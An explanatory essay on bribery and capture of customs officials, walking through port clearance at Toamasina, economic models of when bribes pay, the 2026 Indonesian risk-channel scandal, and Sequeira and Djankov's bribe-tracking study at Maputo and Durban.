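# Bribery and capture of customs gatekeepers as the weak point of border enforcement

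## What does a customs gatekeeper decide, and what can be sold?

A customs administration is the government body that controls goods entering and leaving a country. Its officials collect import duties, enforce bans and licensing rules, and release lawful cargo to its owner. An import duty, or tariff, is usually a percentage of the value of the goods. The World Bank's *Corruption in Customs* puts taxes on trade at 30 to 50 percent of all tax revenue in low-income countries, and cites estimates that some developing countries lose 30 percent or more of their customs revenue to corruption.

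Customs gatekeepers are inspectors and anyone else whose decision lets goods through a border post or port, including port workers and the people who control the customs computer system. They can sell their discretion, meaning their freedom to decide a case without having to justify the choice to someone else. In *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2020) counted about 17 inspectors a year at Toamasina, the main port of Madagascar. Each oversaw about $17 million in tax revenue annually, or 1.3 percent of everything the country collected. Writers on AI now ask the same question about gatekeepers at the boundaries of AI agent economies, markets in which AI agents would trade with one another largely apart from the human economy.

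### One container through clearance

An importer owes $10,000 on a container of goods worth $50,000 if the tariff is 20 percent. This example leaves out value added tax, which many countries also charge at the border and which makes declaring a false value even more profitable. The steps below follow the procedure that Chalendard and colleagues describe at the port of Toamasina. The port uses ASYCUDA, customs software that a United Nations agency developed and more than 90 countries have adopted, so the outline should hold for many other ports.

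Clearance begins with paperwork, which a customs broker, also called a clearing agent, usually submits for the importer. The broker also deals with customs on the importer's behalf. *Corruption and firm behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2014) describes a system in Mozambique and South Africa in which the law barred firms from dealing directly with customs or port staff. Clearing agents there made all payments, including bribes, and charged them to their clients.

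In the declaration, the broker states the goods' type, origin, weight and value. Officials decide little at this point beyond how quickly to process the papers and whether the declaration matches the ship's manifest, and they can sell both decisions. *Integrity in Customs*, McLinden's chapter in the World Bank's 2005 handbook on customs reform, lists payments to speed up documents and payments to overlook cargo that appears on the manifest but not in the declaration.

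The broker may have their own motive to reduce the duty. Some brokers in Toamasina charge a flat fee per container with all taxes included. Suppose the fee for the $50,000 container is $11,500. The broker has $1,500 left after paying the full $10,000 in duty, but $6,500 to share with an official if the duty is reduced to $5,000. The importer may never learn of it.

At Toamasina, a private contractor, GasyNet, then gives each declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends a channel. Blue means release without inspection, yellow means a document check, and red means a physical inspection of the cargo. For a very small number of doubtful declarations, GasyNet also sends customs its own estimate of the goods' value. Inspectors may change the channel on their own judgement, so a bribe could turn a red container yellow. Whoever writes the scoring rules can also sell leniency for many containers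 at once.

The software then assigns the declaration to an inspector. The rules at Toamasina give each new file to whichever inspector is logged in and has the fewest files waiting. Faster inspectors get more work, but a broker should have no way of predicting who will handle a given container. The port manager can override the assignment, for example when an inspector fails to turn up, and did so for 6 percent of declarations. A bribe at this step buys the choice of inspector. That may be worth more than any other favour for sale, because an importer who has already paid one inspector needs that inspector to get the file. Chalendard and colleagues found strong signs that people at Toamasina paid to choose their inspector.

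The assigned inspector decides what the goods are and what they are worth, which determines the duty. The importer of a $50,000 shipment taxed at 20 percent should owe $10,000. If the inspector accepts a declaration of half the value or half the quantity, the importer owes $5,000. If the inspector accepts a tariff class that carries 5 percent, the duty falls to $2,500. If the inspector accepts a false certificate of origin from a country whose goods enter duty-free, the importer owes nothing.

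In Madagascar's fraud records, undervaluation makes up 67.2 percent of cases, underreported quantities 27.4 percent, misclassification 4.9 percent and false origin 0.5 percent. These shares cover only the fraud that officials chose to record, so they may be a poor guide to what officials took bribes to ignore. Still, it makes sense that undervaluation is the most common type. Sequeira and Djankov note that wheat and sugar have prices quoted on organised markets, while clothing and vehicles do not. If an inspector accepts a low price for a consignment of jackets, a supervisor would struggle to tell whether the inspector was corrupt, careless or right.

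Physical inspection gives the inspector a second set of decisions to sell. McLinden's list includes payments to skip the examination, influence its findings or finish it quickly. Sequeira and Djankov report that a physical check could delay a shipment by up to four days, and that customs officials could threaten one or cite nonexistent irregularities in the paperwork.

Finally the importer or broker pays, and customs releases the goods. Widdowson interviewed officials and traders across Asia, Africa, the Pacific and the Middle East, and his *Bordering on corruption* describes countries where an importer who has paid the duty and received clearance must still negotiate with the customs officer at the cargo terminal. It also describes one administration that tried to detain less cargo. This reduced the local storage operator's income, so the operator offered customs officials a percentage of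 the storage fees to keep detaining cargo.

Officials can also sell decisions outside this sequence. Customs may audit a firm's declarations months later, and an auditor can sell the result. Customs officials grant trusted-trader status, which at Toamasina brings fast clearance with minimal checks. One improper approval could therefore ease clearance for every container the firm imports afterwards. Goods on their way to another country owe no local duty. The importer instead posts a transit bond, a deposit returned once the goods leave. If the $50,000 container enters as transit cargo and a bribed official lets it into the local market, the treasury loses the whole $10,000.

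Robert Klitgaard, whose work McLinden draws on, summarized the general conditions in an informal equation: corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Customs does badly on all three. A trader who dislikes a freight forwarder can hire another, as Widdowson points out, but a country has only one customs administration. Junior officials decide alone on sums far larger than their wages. Many work at remote posts or on night shifts, with little supervision.

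### Bribes that help the payer and bribes that hurt

Sequeira and Djankov classify bribes by their effect on the payer. Collusive corruption leaves the payer better off, usually because the bribe buys a lower duty. Coercive corruption leaves the payer worse off, because the bribe comes on top of what the law already requires.

In the example, an importer who pays an inspector $1,000 to accept the $25,000 valuation spends $6,000 in all and saves $4,000. The inspector gains $1,000 and the treasury loses $5,000. Suppose instead that the importer declares the goods honestly, but the inspector claims they are worth $70,000, which would raise the duty to $14,000. The inspector offers to drop the claim for $1,000. The importer then pays $11,000 in all, $1,000 more than the lawful duty, and the treasury receives the full $10,000.

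What the importer paid has to be compared with the lawful outcome. Compared with the inspector's threat, the second importer also saved $3,000, and almost any extortion would look like a bargain on that basis. Sequeira and Djankov found both kinds of bribe when clearing agents at Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa recorded bribes for their study.

Payments for speed are harder to classify. Sequeira and Djankov count them as collusive, since the importer gets something of value and shares the gain with the official. That seems right if the delay is genuine. But if officials work slowly in order to sell faster service, the importer is paying for something already owed, and the bribe looks coercive. An outsider who sees only the payment often cannot tell these cases apart. Knowing who proposed the bribe does not help, because, as Widdowson observes, either the trader or the official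 may propose any of these deals.

Widdowson also compares who gains and who loses from different bribes. When a bribe buys a false valuation, the official and the trader gain and the government loses revenue. When it buys speed, the official and the trader gain and revenue is unaffected, so some people call speed money a victimless crime. Widdowson disagrees because the payer gains an unfair advantage over competitors and the official uses public power for private profit. Speed money also delays other importers, at least where inspectors are scarce, because their containers move back in the line.

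The distinction matters for enforcement because an extorted importer has a reason to complain, if anyone trustworthy will listen, while an importer who has paid an inspector for a low valuation has good reason to keep quiet, as does the inspector.

### Three ways across untaxed

People can evade tax at a border in three ways. They can avoid the customs post by landing goods on an empty beach or driving them along an unwatched track. They can go through the post and deceive an honest official with a forged invoice or by packing expensive goods behind cheap ones. Or they can bribe the official.

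States use patrols, fences and coastguards against smuggling around the border post, and scanners, weighbridges, price databases, risk scores and physical searches against deception at the post. Bribery defeats both sets of defences. A patrol has no reason to stop a truck that left the port through the main gate, and scanners and databases only produce information that officials must act on. If the invoice price is $25,000 and the database price is $50,000, an honest inspector raises the duty, but a bribed one accepts the invoice. Better information may even help a corrupt inspector decide how large a bribe to ask for, since it shows how much the importer stands to save. The World Bank chapter similarly notes that sophisticated equipment for detecting weapons offers little protection if smugglers can bribe the officials around it.

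Bribing the official also gets the importer a genuine receipt for $5,000 and a genuine release, which neither a smuggler nor a forger can count on. A police officer who stops the truck an hour later will find its papers in order. With each container, a forger risks an inspector opening the box that reveals the fraud.

A bribed customs official does not handle every record of a shipment. The company that runs Toamasina's container terminal weighs containers on arrival, and exporting countries keep their own figures for what they shipped. Chalendard and colleagues used both sources to estimate how much duty importers should have paid. But another official has to pursue any discrepancy to collect the unpaid duty, and that official could be bribed not to.

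### Bribery and capture

An ordinary bribe buys a single decision. The importer and the official have to strike a new deal for each container, and the deal can fall through if the official changes shift or is transferred. Capture is lasting private control over a customs office, its staff assignments or its rules. It removes the need to negotiate over each container, because the office's routine work already favours whoever controls it.

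In February 2026 Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission detained 12 customs employees and five people from a logistics firm, Blueray Cargo. According to The Jakarta Post's *Scandal closes in on Djaka, customs outsource gains traction* (2026), investigators allege that the firm paid Rp 91.3 billion, about $5.5 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They also allege that one of the suspects ordered changes to the risk system's parameters so that the firm's shipments, some containing restricted goods, consistently took the green channel, Indonesia's route for low-risk cargo.

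According to investigators cited in *Develop Import Cases, KPK Arrests Customs Director General Officer*, from the Indonesian news site VOI, an official had his staff draft new rules for the red channel. The enforcement directorate then sent the rules to the directorate that runs the customs information system, and monthly payments followed. In November 2026 a court sentenced the former director of enforcement, Rizal, to nine years in prison for bribery over imports of counterfeit goods, and two other former officials to six and seven years (CNN Indonesia, *Kasus Suap Impor, Eks Direktur Bea Cukai Rizal Divonis 9 Tahun Penjara*, 2026).

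If the investigators' account of the settings is right, the payments bought more than a series of favours, though perhaps less than control of a whole customs office. When an inspector waves through a container that the system has marked red, the file shows a departure from the rules, and a supervisor can ask why. A change to the settings is harder for an honest colleague to notice, because the system marks the container green, the officer at the gate follows procedure, and the inspectors who work the red channel never see it.

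## When does a bribe pay both the official and the importer?

A bribe over a container benefits both sides only if the inspector receives enough to cover the risk of dismissal and a fine, and the importer pays less than the lawful duty.

### The deal condition

Call the bribe b, and let p be the chance that the state catches the official who takes it. An official whom the state catches loses the bribe, pays a fine F and loses the job rent R, which is the value of keeping the post rather than taking the next best job. Otherwise the official keeps b. Taking the bribe is worthwhile if

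(1 − p)b ≥ p(R + F)

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the smallest acceptable bribe, p(R + F)/(1 − p).

The importer will pay at most the duty saved, G, less any expected penalty. Leave the penalty out for now, so that an importer whom the state catches gets the bribe back, pays the overdue duty and owes nothing more. A deal then exists when the official's minimum is below G, which works out as

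p < G/(G + R + F)

Suppose a customs post pays $3,000 a year more than the next best job and the official expects to hold it for ten more years. Ignoring interest, R is $30,000. A fine of $6,000 brings the official's stake, R + F, to $36,000. Halving the declared value of the $50,000 container in the earlier example saves the importer $5,000. A detection rate of 5,000/41,000, or about 12 percent, stops that deal. At a detection rate of 5 percent, the official's minimum bribe is about $1,900, and any bribe between that and $5,000 leaves both better off.

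If the consignment is worth ten times as much, the duty saved is $50,000. Stopping the deal then requires a detection rate of 50,000/86,000, or about 58 percent. The official's minimum at 5 percent detection is still $1,900, but the importer can now offer up to $50,000. The duty saved grows with the value of the goods, while the official's pay stays fixed. Stopping this deal at the old 12 percent detection rate would require raising the official's stake tenfold, to $360,000.

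These dollar figures are invented, but any fixed stake gives the same pattern as G grows. The condition leaves out officials who would refuse a bribe of any size. It also leaves out the possibility that p rises with G, since a $50,000 shortfall may attract more attention than a $5,000 one, though p would have to rise a lot to offset the larger G.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derive a general version of the condition with fines on both sides. The importer and the official agree on a bribe if their expected fines total less than their joint gain from the deal. Fining the importer deters the bribe as much as an equal expected fine on the official, because a fine on the importer lowers the most they will offer and a fine on the official raises the least they will accept.

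If the importer must pay the overdue duty plus a fine of twice that amount, the detection rate needed to stop the $5,000 deal falls from 12 to about 10 percent, and the rate for the $50,000 deal falls from 58 to 27 percent. Because this fine grows with the evasion, the required rate never goes above one third, however valuable the cargo. But nobody can collect a fine from an importer with no money. Polinsky and Shavell cap every fine at the offender's wealth, and a shell company set up to import a few containers may own almost nothing.

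The condition gives a range of possible bribes, and bargaining determines the amount. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an enforcer with 70 percent of the bargaining power gets a $7,000 bribe from an offender facing a $10,000 fine. If the inspector and importer above split the gain equally and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the bribe is about $3,400 on the small deal and $26,000 on the large one.

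Some bribery deals fail even when both sides could gain. Polinsky and Shavell note that an official can take the money and come back for more, that the payer can threaten to expose the official, and that either may misjudge what the other will accept. Customs brokers probably solve much of this problem. A broker who clears containers every week knows the going rate, and an inspector who demands a second payment risks losing the broker's future business.

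### Can higher pay close the gap?

The idea of paying enforcers to stay honest goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would hurt. The MIT economist Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, gives a one-period version. If w is the official's wage and v the wage in the next best job, the official is indifferent to a bribe b when

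w − v = b(1 − p)/p

This is the deal condition with no fine and a job rent equal to one period's extra pay. At 5 percent detection, the extra pay must be 19 times the bribe, so it takes $95,000 in extra pay to deter an official from accepting a $5,000 bribe. Less is enough if the official expects to collect the extra pay for many years, since dismissal would end all of those future payments. An inspector close to retirement has little to lose from dismissal unless it also means losing a pension.

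High pay is expensive even when it works. Becker and Stigler proposed charging recruits an entrance fee equal to the value of the pay premium, which they would earn back over an honest career. In theory, the state could then set a very large premium and fee and audit almost nobody. Olken points out that the state would then be tempted to dismiss officials without cause and resell their jobs. Recruits in a poor country would also struggle to raise the money. Where a customs post sells for a high price and the official salary is low, the buyer presumably expects to earn the money back in bribes.

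The job rent can also include future bribes. Olken summarises a 2008 study by Niehaus and Sukhtankar of an Indian employment programme in which officials added fake workers to the rolls. When theft from projects that paid by the day became more lucrative, theft from projects that paid by the piece fell, apparently because officials had more to lose. An inspector at a lucrative terminal may be cautious for the same reason. Frequent transfers make it harder for brokers to build relationships with officials, but they also remove this caution. Sequeira and Djankov (2010) report in *An Empirical Study of Corruption in Ports* that customs in Maputo sometimes moved officials after as little as six weeks. They expected officials with short time horizons to extract the highest bribes.

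It is also easy to overstate p, because an audit does not always lead to punishment. In an experiment on Indonesian village road projects, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent. The share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points, but roughly 19 percent still disappeared. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural failures such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. Similarly, a customs auditor who finds a low valuation on a consignment of jackets has not proved that an official took a bribe.

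Detection may also depend on colleagues. In another of Olken's examples, the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. With the $36,000 stake, a $5,000 deal pays only if about 88 percent of the office is already corrupt, while a $50,000 deal pays once about 42 percent is. Two similar offices could therefore end up with one mostly honest and the other almost entirely corrupt. Olken concludes that a temporary raise or crackdown could have a permanent effect. By the same logic, a temporary surge in valuable cargo might corrupt an office permanently.

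### The case for paying little and tolerating bribes

Deterring bribes can cost more than the bribes do. Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, asked which wage for tax inspectors brings in the most revenue after administrative costs, when some recruits are honest and the government cannot tell which. They compared three policies:

- A reservation wage matches what the inspector could earn elsewhere.
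- An efficiency wage is high enough to deter bribery.
- A capitulation wage is below what the inspector could earn elsewhere, so only dishonest people take the job.

In a hypothetical customs office, each inspector handles $100,000 of duty a year, and a corrupt inspector leaves half of it uncollected in return for $25,000 in bribes. The reservation wage is $5,000, the pay in the next best job, and half the recruits at that wage are honest. Paying it brings in an average of $75,000 per inspector, or $70,000 after wages. A capitulation wage of $1,000 attracts only corrupt recruits, so it brings in $50,000 per inspector, or $49,000 after wages.

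The result for the efficiency wage depends on how much an inspector loses if dismissed. Suppose the state has a 10 percent chance each year of catching a corrupt inspector. If dismissal costs one year's premium, the premium has to be $225,000 and the state loses money on every inspector. If dismissal costs ten years of premiums, a premium of $22,500 a year is enough. The state then keeps $72,500 per inspector, slightly more than under the reservation wage.

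Capitulation raises net revenue when honest recruits are scarce. If the government cannot pay an efficiency wage and fewer than 8 percent of recruits at $5,000 are honest, the extra $4,000 in wages brings in less than $4,000 in extra duty. Later models reach similar conclusions. *Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring* (Wadho, 2012) lets the government choose both wages and how much to audit, and finds that deterring bribery can still cost so much that the government nets more by tolerating it. Caserta, Ferrante and Reito also find that a government may profit from setting the lowest possible wage and ignoring bribery.

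There is some evidence that dishonest people seek government jobs. In a 2013 study by Hanna and Wang, which Olken's lecture covers, Indian students rolled a die 42 times in private and earned money based on the total they reported. Students who reported high totals were about 6 percentage points more likely to want a government job. The estimate is imprecise, and wanting a government job is very different from taking bribes in customs, but the result suggests that governments should not assume half their applicants are honest.

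The argument for capitulation is weakest where customs does more than raise revenue. Net revenue doesn't count the money extorted from importers, the sales lost by honest competitors, or the banned goods that cross the border. A government might accept losing half the duty on jackets, but the same inspectors also decide whether to let in a container of weapons. The policy would also be hard to reverse, because by then everyone in the office would have joined for the bribes.

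### Paying inspectors for the fraud they find

An inspector on a flat salary has no reason to look hard for fraud unless he expects a bribe. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied this problem using the case of an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and found that a heavier penalty for corruption can increase pollution.

The same thing could happen in customs. Suppose an inspector can take a $3,000 bribe to ignore a $5,000 fraud, and therefore searches half the suspicious containers. An importer who cheats expects to pay $1,500 in bribes. If harsh penalties end the bribery, the inspector has nothing to gain from searching and checks only one container in ten. The importer then expects to pay $500 in recovered duty, so ending the bribery has made cheating cheaper.

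Mookherjee and Png still conclude that society should wipe out corruption, because bribes are an inefficient way to motivate an inspector. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion depends on assuming that fines have no upper limit. The alternative to bribes is to pay inspectors for reporting, so that an inspector who takes a bribe gives up a reward. Becker and Stigler had the related idea of making enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation.

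A reward can grow with the value of the cargo, just as a fine on the importer can. The table gives the detection rate that stops a deal when the official's stake is $36,000.

| Duty saved | Dismissal and fine for the official only | Plus a fine on the importer of twice the duty | Instead, a reward to the official of 40 percent of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| $50,000 | 58% | 27% | 35% |
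| $500,000 | 93% | 33% | 56% |

Unlike fines on importers, rewards for reporting fraud can lead officials to accuse honest people. Suppose the state uncovers one false accusation in ten, and the official then loses the same $36,000. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a false accusation is profitable whenever the reward is above $4,000, and the reward here is $20,000 (40 percent of $50,000). An official can also extort money from an honest importer just by making a credible threat to file a false report.

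Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward is either just low enough to make false accusations unprofitable, which leaves some bribery, or just high enough to end bribery, which leaves some extortion. High rewards seem ill-suited to customs, because an honest importer of jackets would struggle to prove that an inspector had priced them too high.

### When several officials want a share

The discussion so far has assumed that one official decides everything, but a container usually needs several approvals. *Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) argues that the structure of government largely determines how much corruption there is.

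In corruption without theft, the official passes the full official price to the government and charges a bribe on top, while in corruption with theft, the official passes on nothing. Lecture notes from the University of Oslo explain that without theft, the official must hand over the official price for each sale, so the buyer always pays more than that. With theft, the sale costs the official nothing, so the buyer may pay less. Extorting a bribe over a correct declaration is corruption without theft, and halving the valuation is theft of half the duty.

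If two inspectors can each clear the same container and neither steals from the treasury, importers go to whichever asks for the smaller bribe, so bribes fall. But if both steal, they compete by charging importers less duty, and the treasury loses more. Competition among importers also spreads theft. An importer who has bought a low valuation can undersell an honest rival, who then has a reason to bribe an inspector too.

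Several officials who each control a separate approval reduce trade more than one official who controls them all. Suppose importers would send 100 containers a week through a border post if nobody asked for bribes, and one fewer for every $10 of total bribes per container. A single official collects the most by charging $500 per container, which brings in $25,000 a week from 50 containers.

If two officials must each approve a container and they set their bribes independently, neither considers that a higher bribe also reduces the other's business. Both end up charging $333, so each container pays $667, only 33 cross, and the two officials collect about $22,000 in total. With four officials, each container pays $800, 20 cross, and the officials collect $16,000. The importers, the treasury and the officials would all do better if one boss set a single bribe and shared it out. Organised corruption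 therefore looks better to traders than chaotic corruption, which may be one reason they put up with it.

There is some evidence for the mechanism. A 2009 study by Olken and Barron, which Sequeira and Djankov cite, found that the level of bribes at police roadposts in Indonesia depended on how well officials could coordinate in setting them.

When a bribe buys a lower duty, requiring several officials to agree can help the treasury. If three officials must all agree to the $5,000 fraud, each with a $36,000 stake and a 5 percent risk, their minimum bribes total about $5,700, which is more than the fraud is worth. The $50,000 fraud still easily covers the bribes. Splitting up authority protects best against small frauds, but it also gives more people the chance to extort honest importers.

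Shleifer and Vishny also argue that secrecy makes bribery more damaging than a tax of the same size. For example, an official who wants to hide bribes might favour goods with no published price over goods an auditor could easily value.

### Corrupt superiors

The detection rates above all rest on the assumption that whoever catches the official is honest, which Polinsky and Shavell state explicitly. Without that assumption, the calculations change a great deal.

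Suppose a supervisor notices half of an inspector's corrupt deals. If the supervisor is honest, the inspector would want at least $36,000 per deal, which would make the $5,000 fraud unprofitable. But the supervisor may also take a bribe to stay quiet. If the supervisor has $100,000 at stake and a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the smallest bribe the supervisor will accept is about $5,300. The inspector expects to pay that half the time, so a bribe of about $2,600 from the importer is enough. The $5,000 fraud is then profitable again, even though the detection rate is four times the one that should have stopped it.

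Raising the inspector's salary does not change this minimum, because the inspector no longer expects to lose the job. A higher salary may only let the supervisor charge more for silence. A greedy supervisor could make small frauds unprofitable for the inspector, but an honest supervisor would be much better.

*Corruption as a Gamble* (Cadot, 1987) models an official who grants a permit on the basis of a test and can ask the applicant for a bribe. When neither side has full information, several stable levels of corruption are possible, and corruption in one tier of the administration affects the other tiers. Course notes on Cadot describe a version in which an applicant who finds the demand too high reports the official, who then loses the job. Higher wages could therefore make bribes smaller but more common, because a more careful official asks for less and more applicants pay.

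Carrillo (2000), in *Corruption in Hierarchies*, finds that raising wages and tightening supervision can increase total bribery when corruption can spread through a three-level organisation. This can happen if the organisation promotes from within or if superiors decide how hard to monitor, and both are usually true of a customs service. Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, raises the same worry about customs reform, since senior officials may tolerate or take part in their subordinates' corruption.

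## What did tracking bribes at Maputo and Durban show?

The models in the previous section require data on how often importers pay bribes, how much, and to whom, which the people involved normally hide. Sequeira and Djankov got this data from clearing agents, who recorded every bribe they paid on a sample of shipments through Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa between March 2007 and July 2008.

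The two ports compete for importers in north-eastern South Africa, many of whom can use either one. Johannesburg is 586 km from Maputo and 578 km from Durban, and firms the researchers surveyed rated the ports about equally, at 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5. Sequeira and Djankov could therefore also examine whether bribery changes where cargo goes.

### How the clearing agents collected the data

The researchers first asked freight forwarders which clearing agents had a reputation for corruption. They grouped the agents by reputation, size and years in business, then drew eight at random from the groups. They kept the sample small because the payments were illegal and they thought discretion would make the records more accurate.

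Each agent had 20 to 25 clients and tracked every third shipment on a weekly list. The sample came to 1,300 shipments, about half at each port and more than 90 percent of them imports. For each shipment, the agent noted the cargo, its value, the dates of arrival and clearance, and the likely storage bill. If there was a bribe, the agent recorded who took it, how much it was, what it was for, and whether it raised or lowered the client's costs. Sequeira and Djankov used that last entry to tell coercive bribes from collusive ones.

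They also tested whether the agents told the truth. For 800 shipments, agents switched at random between recording alone and with an observer, who had worked in shipping and looked like any other clerk.

To study the importers' side, researchers also surveyed 220 trucking companies about their costs and prices, and checked the quotes by contacting about 100 transport firms while posing as customers. They asked 240 firms in the area that both ports serve which port they used and why. Four agents tracked 50 shipments through the land border between Mozambique and South Africa.

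### Who was in a position to ask

A customs official can see a shipment's papers, value and owner, and can dispute any of them. A dock worker moves or guards containers, often without knowing what is inside. Sequeira and Djankov therefore expected customs officials to be able to demand much larger bribes than dock workers, wherever they had the chance.

Customs officials had the chance to take bribes in Maputo, where clearing agents filed their papers in person. In Durban, agents filed online before the cargo arrived and rarely met a customs official. Durban's dock workers had more opportunity than its customs officials. The container terminals were still public, and a transport union with about 82,000 members protected the workers' jobs. Private firms ran the port in Maputo and the bulk terminals in Durban, and bribes to port workers were lower in both places than at Durban's container terminals.

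Maputo's officials also changed posts far more often than Durban's dock workers, who kept theirs for years. After Mozambique merged its customs service into the tax authority in 2006, it began giving officials short postings, some of only six weeks, before moving them to another terminal or port. Bribes vary a lot between terminals, so an official at a lucrative one knew the next posting might pay far less and had reason to take as much as possible straight away.

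Sequeira and Djankov could not test the effect of rotation separately, because it applied to customs throughout Maputo and not to Durban's dock workers. The same is true of online filing. Their results are consistent with both having mattered, but don't show how much each contributed.

### The transit bond

South African firms that import through Maputo pay South African duty when the goods enter South Africa, as they would if the ship had docked at Durban. But the cargo first crosses roughly 80 to 120 km of Mozambique, so Mozambican customs asks for a transit bond, which in principle equals the duty that would be due if the goods stayed in Mozambique.

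The clearing agent pays this deposit at the port and gets it back, on average, within ten working days of proving that the goods have left.

The $50,000 container described earlier faces a Mozambican duty of 20 percent, so the correct bond is $10,000. An official who claims the goods are worth $70,000 can demand $14,000 instead. The importer would eventually get the extra $4,000 back, and borrowing it for two weeks at 10 percent a year costs only about $15. But the clearing agent needs the cash immediately, while the container waits. If the agent calls the client to ask for another $4,000, or for a few hundred dollars to bribe the official, the client can't easily check whether the agent is telling the truth.

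Mozambican importers bribed officials to lower their duty. South African importers, who owed no Mozambican duty, bribed the same officials not to inflate the bond.

### What the agents paid, and to whom

| | Maputo | Durban |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments with a bribe | 53% | 36% |
| Mean bribe | $275 | $95 |
| Mean bribe relative to port costs | 129% | 32% |
| Mean bribe relative to total shipping costs | 14% | 4% |
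| Main recipients, by share of payments | Customs officials, 80% | Document clerks, 39%; port security, 24% |
| Common reasons | Evading duty, 41% | Skipping the truck queue, 33%; avoiding storage charges, 30% |
| Estimated addition to the recipient's monthly salary | 600% | 144% |

Sequeira and Djankov also give 34 percent for the share of Durban shipments with a bribe, in the introduction to the 2014 article, without explaining the difference. The mean bribe covers only shipments on which somebody paid. Averaged over all shipments, bribes came to about $145 per shipment in Maputo and $34 in Durban, so the gap between the ports is proportionally wider than the gap in mean bribes.

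In Maputo, customs officials took an even larger share of the bribe money than of the number of payments. Their mean bribe was $344, against $42 for a dock worker, so they collected roughly 95 percent of the total. In Durban, they received one payment in ten, with a mean of $35. The people who allocated space on ships there also received one payment in ten, but their mean bribe was $294, which gave them about a third of all the bribe money.

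Less than 1 percent of bribes in Durban were paid to evade duty. This is the study's best evidence that the place where an agent meets an official determines what a bribe can buy. It doesn't show that Durban's importers paid their duty in full, since they could still have lied to customs online.

Many of Durban's bribes concerned storage. The port allowed three days of free storage on the docks, compared with 21 in Maputo, and customs clearance typically took about four days at either port. A dock worker could claim that congestion required moving the container to an expensive depot, and neither the importer nor the clearing agent could check. Agents usually paid the bribe before the three free days were up, which is why Sequeira and Djankov count these bribes as coercive. They estimate that doubling the expected storage bill raised the chance of a bribe by 30 percent.

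In Maputo, the tariff mattered most to whether a bribe was paid. A duty of 20 percent rather than 2.5 percent raised the chance of a bribe by an estimated 18 percent. A later study by Sequeira, cited by Bensassi and Jarreau (2019), found that bribes fell when tariffs did.

Maputo officials who took bribes to lower duty may have done it mainly by accepting false quantities. Goods without a published price, such as clothing, were no more likely to involve a bribe than goods with one. In trade between South Africa and Mozambique, the gap between what exporters and importers reported was also larger for quantities than for values. Madagascar's fraud records, by contrast, show far more undervaluation than missing quantities, but they leave out any fraud that officials took bribes to ignore.

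### What a bribe was worth to each side

The salary estimates rest on simple assumptions. A Maputo customs official clears about 50 shipments a month and takes bribes on 53 percent of them. Each bribe is worth about 24 percent of a month's pay, so the bribes add up to more than six times the official's salary. A Durban port worker handles 100 shipments a month, and each bribe is worth 4 percent of a month's pay.

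These percentages seem to describe the median bribe, as Sequeira and Djankov wrote in their 2010 working paper, rather than the mean, as stated in the 2014 article. A Maputo official earned about $692 a month, and $275 is 40 percent of that. Bribe income comes to about ten times the salary if the calculation uses the mean customs bribe and counts only the four-fifths of payments that went to customs. Either figure is too high if officials had to share the money with a supervisor.

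This salary was among the highest in Mozambique's public administration, which suggests that good pay alone is not enough to prevent bribery. That fits the deal condition in the previous section, where the risk of losing a well-paid job deters only officials who might get caught.

The bribes also cost importers far less than the duty they evaded. The 2014 article puts a bribe to evade duty at about 0.2 percent of the duty, while the 2010 paper puts the median at 6 percent. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the data for a typical shipment. The median Maputo shipment was worth $17,000, so at a 20 percent rate the duty would be $3,400. The median bribe was around $190, just under 6 percent of that.

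Even at 6 percent, the importer kept nearly all of the gain. An equal split would have given the official about half the duty evaded. Economists use the term Tullock paradox for the fact that bribes are often tiny compared with what they buy. The small bribes suggest that Maputo's officials saw little risk in the deals, since their minimum price would otherwise have been higher, and that they had less bargaining power than their position implies.

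The treasury did worst. Sequeira and Djankov estimate that evasion at Maputo cost the government as much as cutting the average tariff by five percentage points would have. That is $2,500 on a container of goods worth $50,000, about eight times a $300 bribe.

### Why some bribes attract cargo and others drive it away

Suppose a Mozambican importer pays a $300 bribe to have the $10,000 duty on a container halved. The importer saves $4,700, so the bribe makes Maputo cheaper to use. A South African importer with an identical container pays $300 to have an inflated bond reduced to $10,000. Only the bond is refundable, and the South African duty is the same at either port, so the bribe makes Maputo $300 more expensive for this importer.

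Mozambican firms had no practical alternative to Maputo, so the clearest evidence on port choice comes from South African firms, which could use Durban instead. To separate fear of bribes from other reasons to avoid Maputo, Sequeira and Djankov used the Mozambican tariff code. This code does not affect the duty a South African firm finally pays and has almost no correlation with the South African code (0.02), but it sets the size of the bond, and so how much an official can threaten to add. If South African firms avoid Maputo when their goods fall in a high Mozambican tariff class, bribery is the most likely reason.

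Firms shipping high-tariff goods were less likely to choose Maputo, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2014 article describes a fall of about 13 percent in the probability of choosing Maputo when the tariff rises from 2.5 to 20 percent. The 2010 paper gives 22 to 23 percent for high-tariff goods. In the 2014 regressions that compare high-tariff with low-tariff goods directly, the difference is 30 to 35 percentage points. These results come from only 62 to 77 firms.

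The size of the bond probably doesn't explain why firms would send a truck hundreds of kilometres further. A higher tariff means a bigger bond, which ties up more of a firm's cash even when every official is honest. For the $50,000 container, the bond rises from $1,250 to $10,000, but borrowing the difference for two weeks costs only about $34 at 10 percent interest. The firms also told the researchers that the bond was not a major obstacle, though it may have been for small firms that could not borrow.

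The 2010 paper also looks at whether bribes changed what firms bought abroad. When expected bribes were one standard deviation higher, South African firms bought about 3 percent more of their inputs at home, while Mozambican firms bought about 7 percent less at home. This is what one would expect if coercive bribes discourage imports and collusive bribes encourage them. The evidence is weak, because importing more may itself change the bribes a firm pays, and the 2014 article omits the result.

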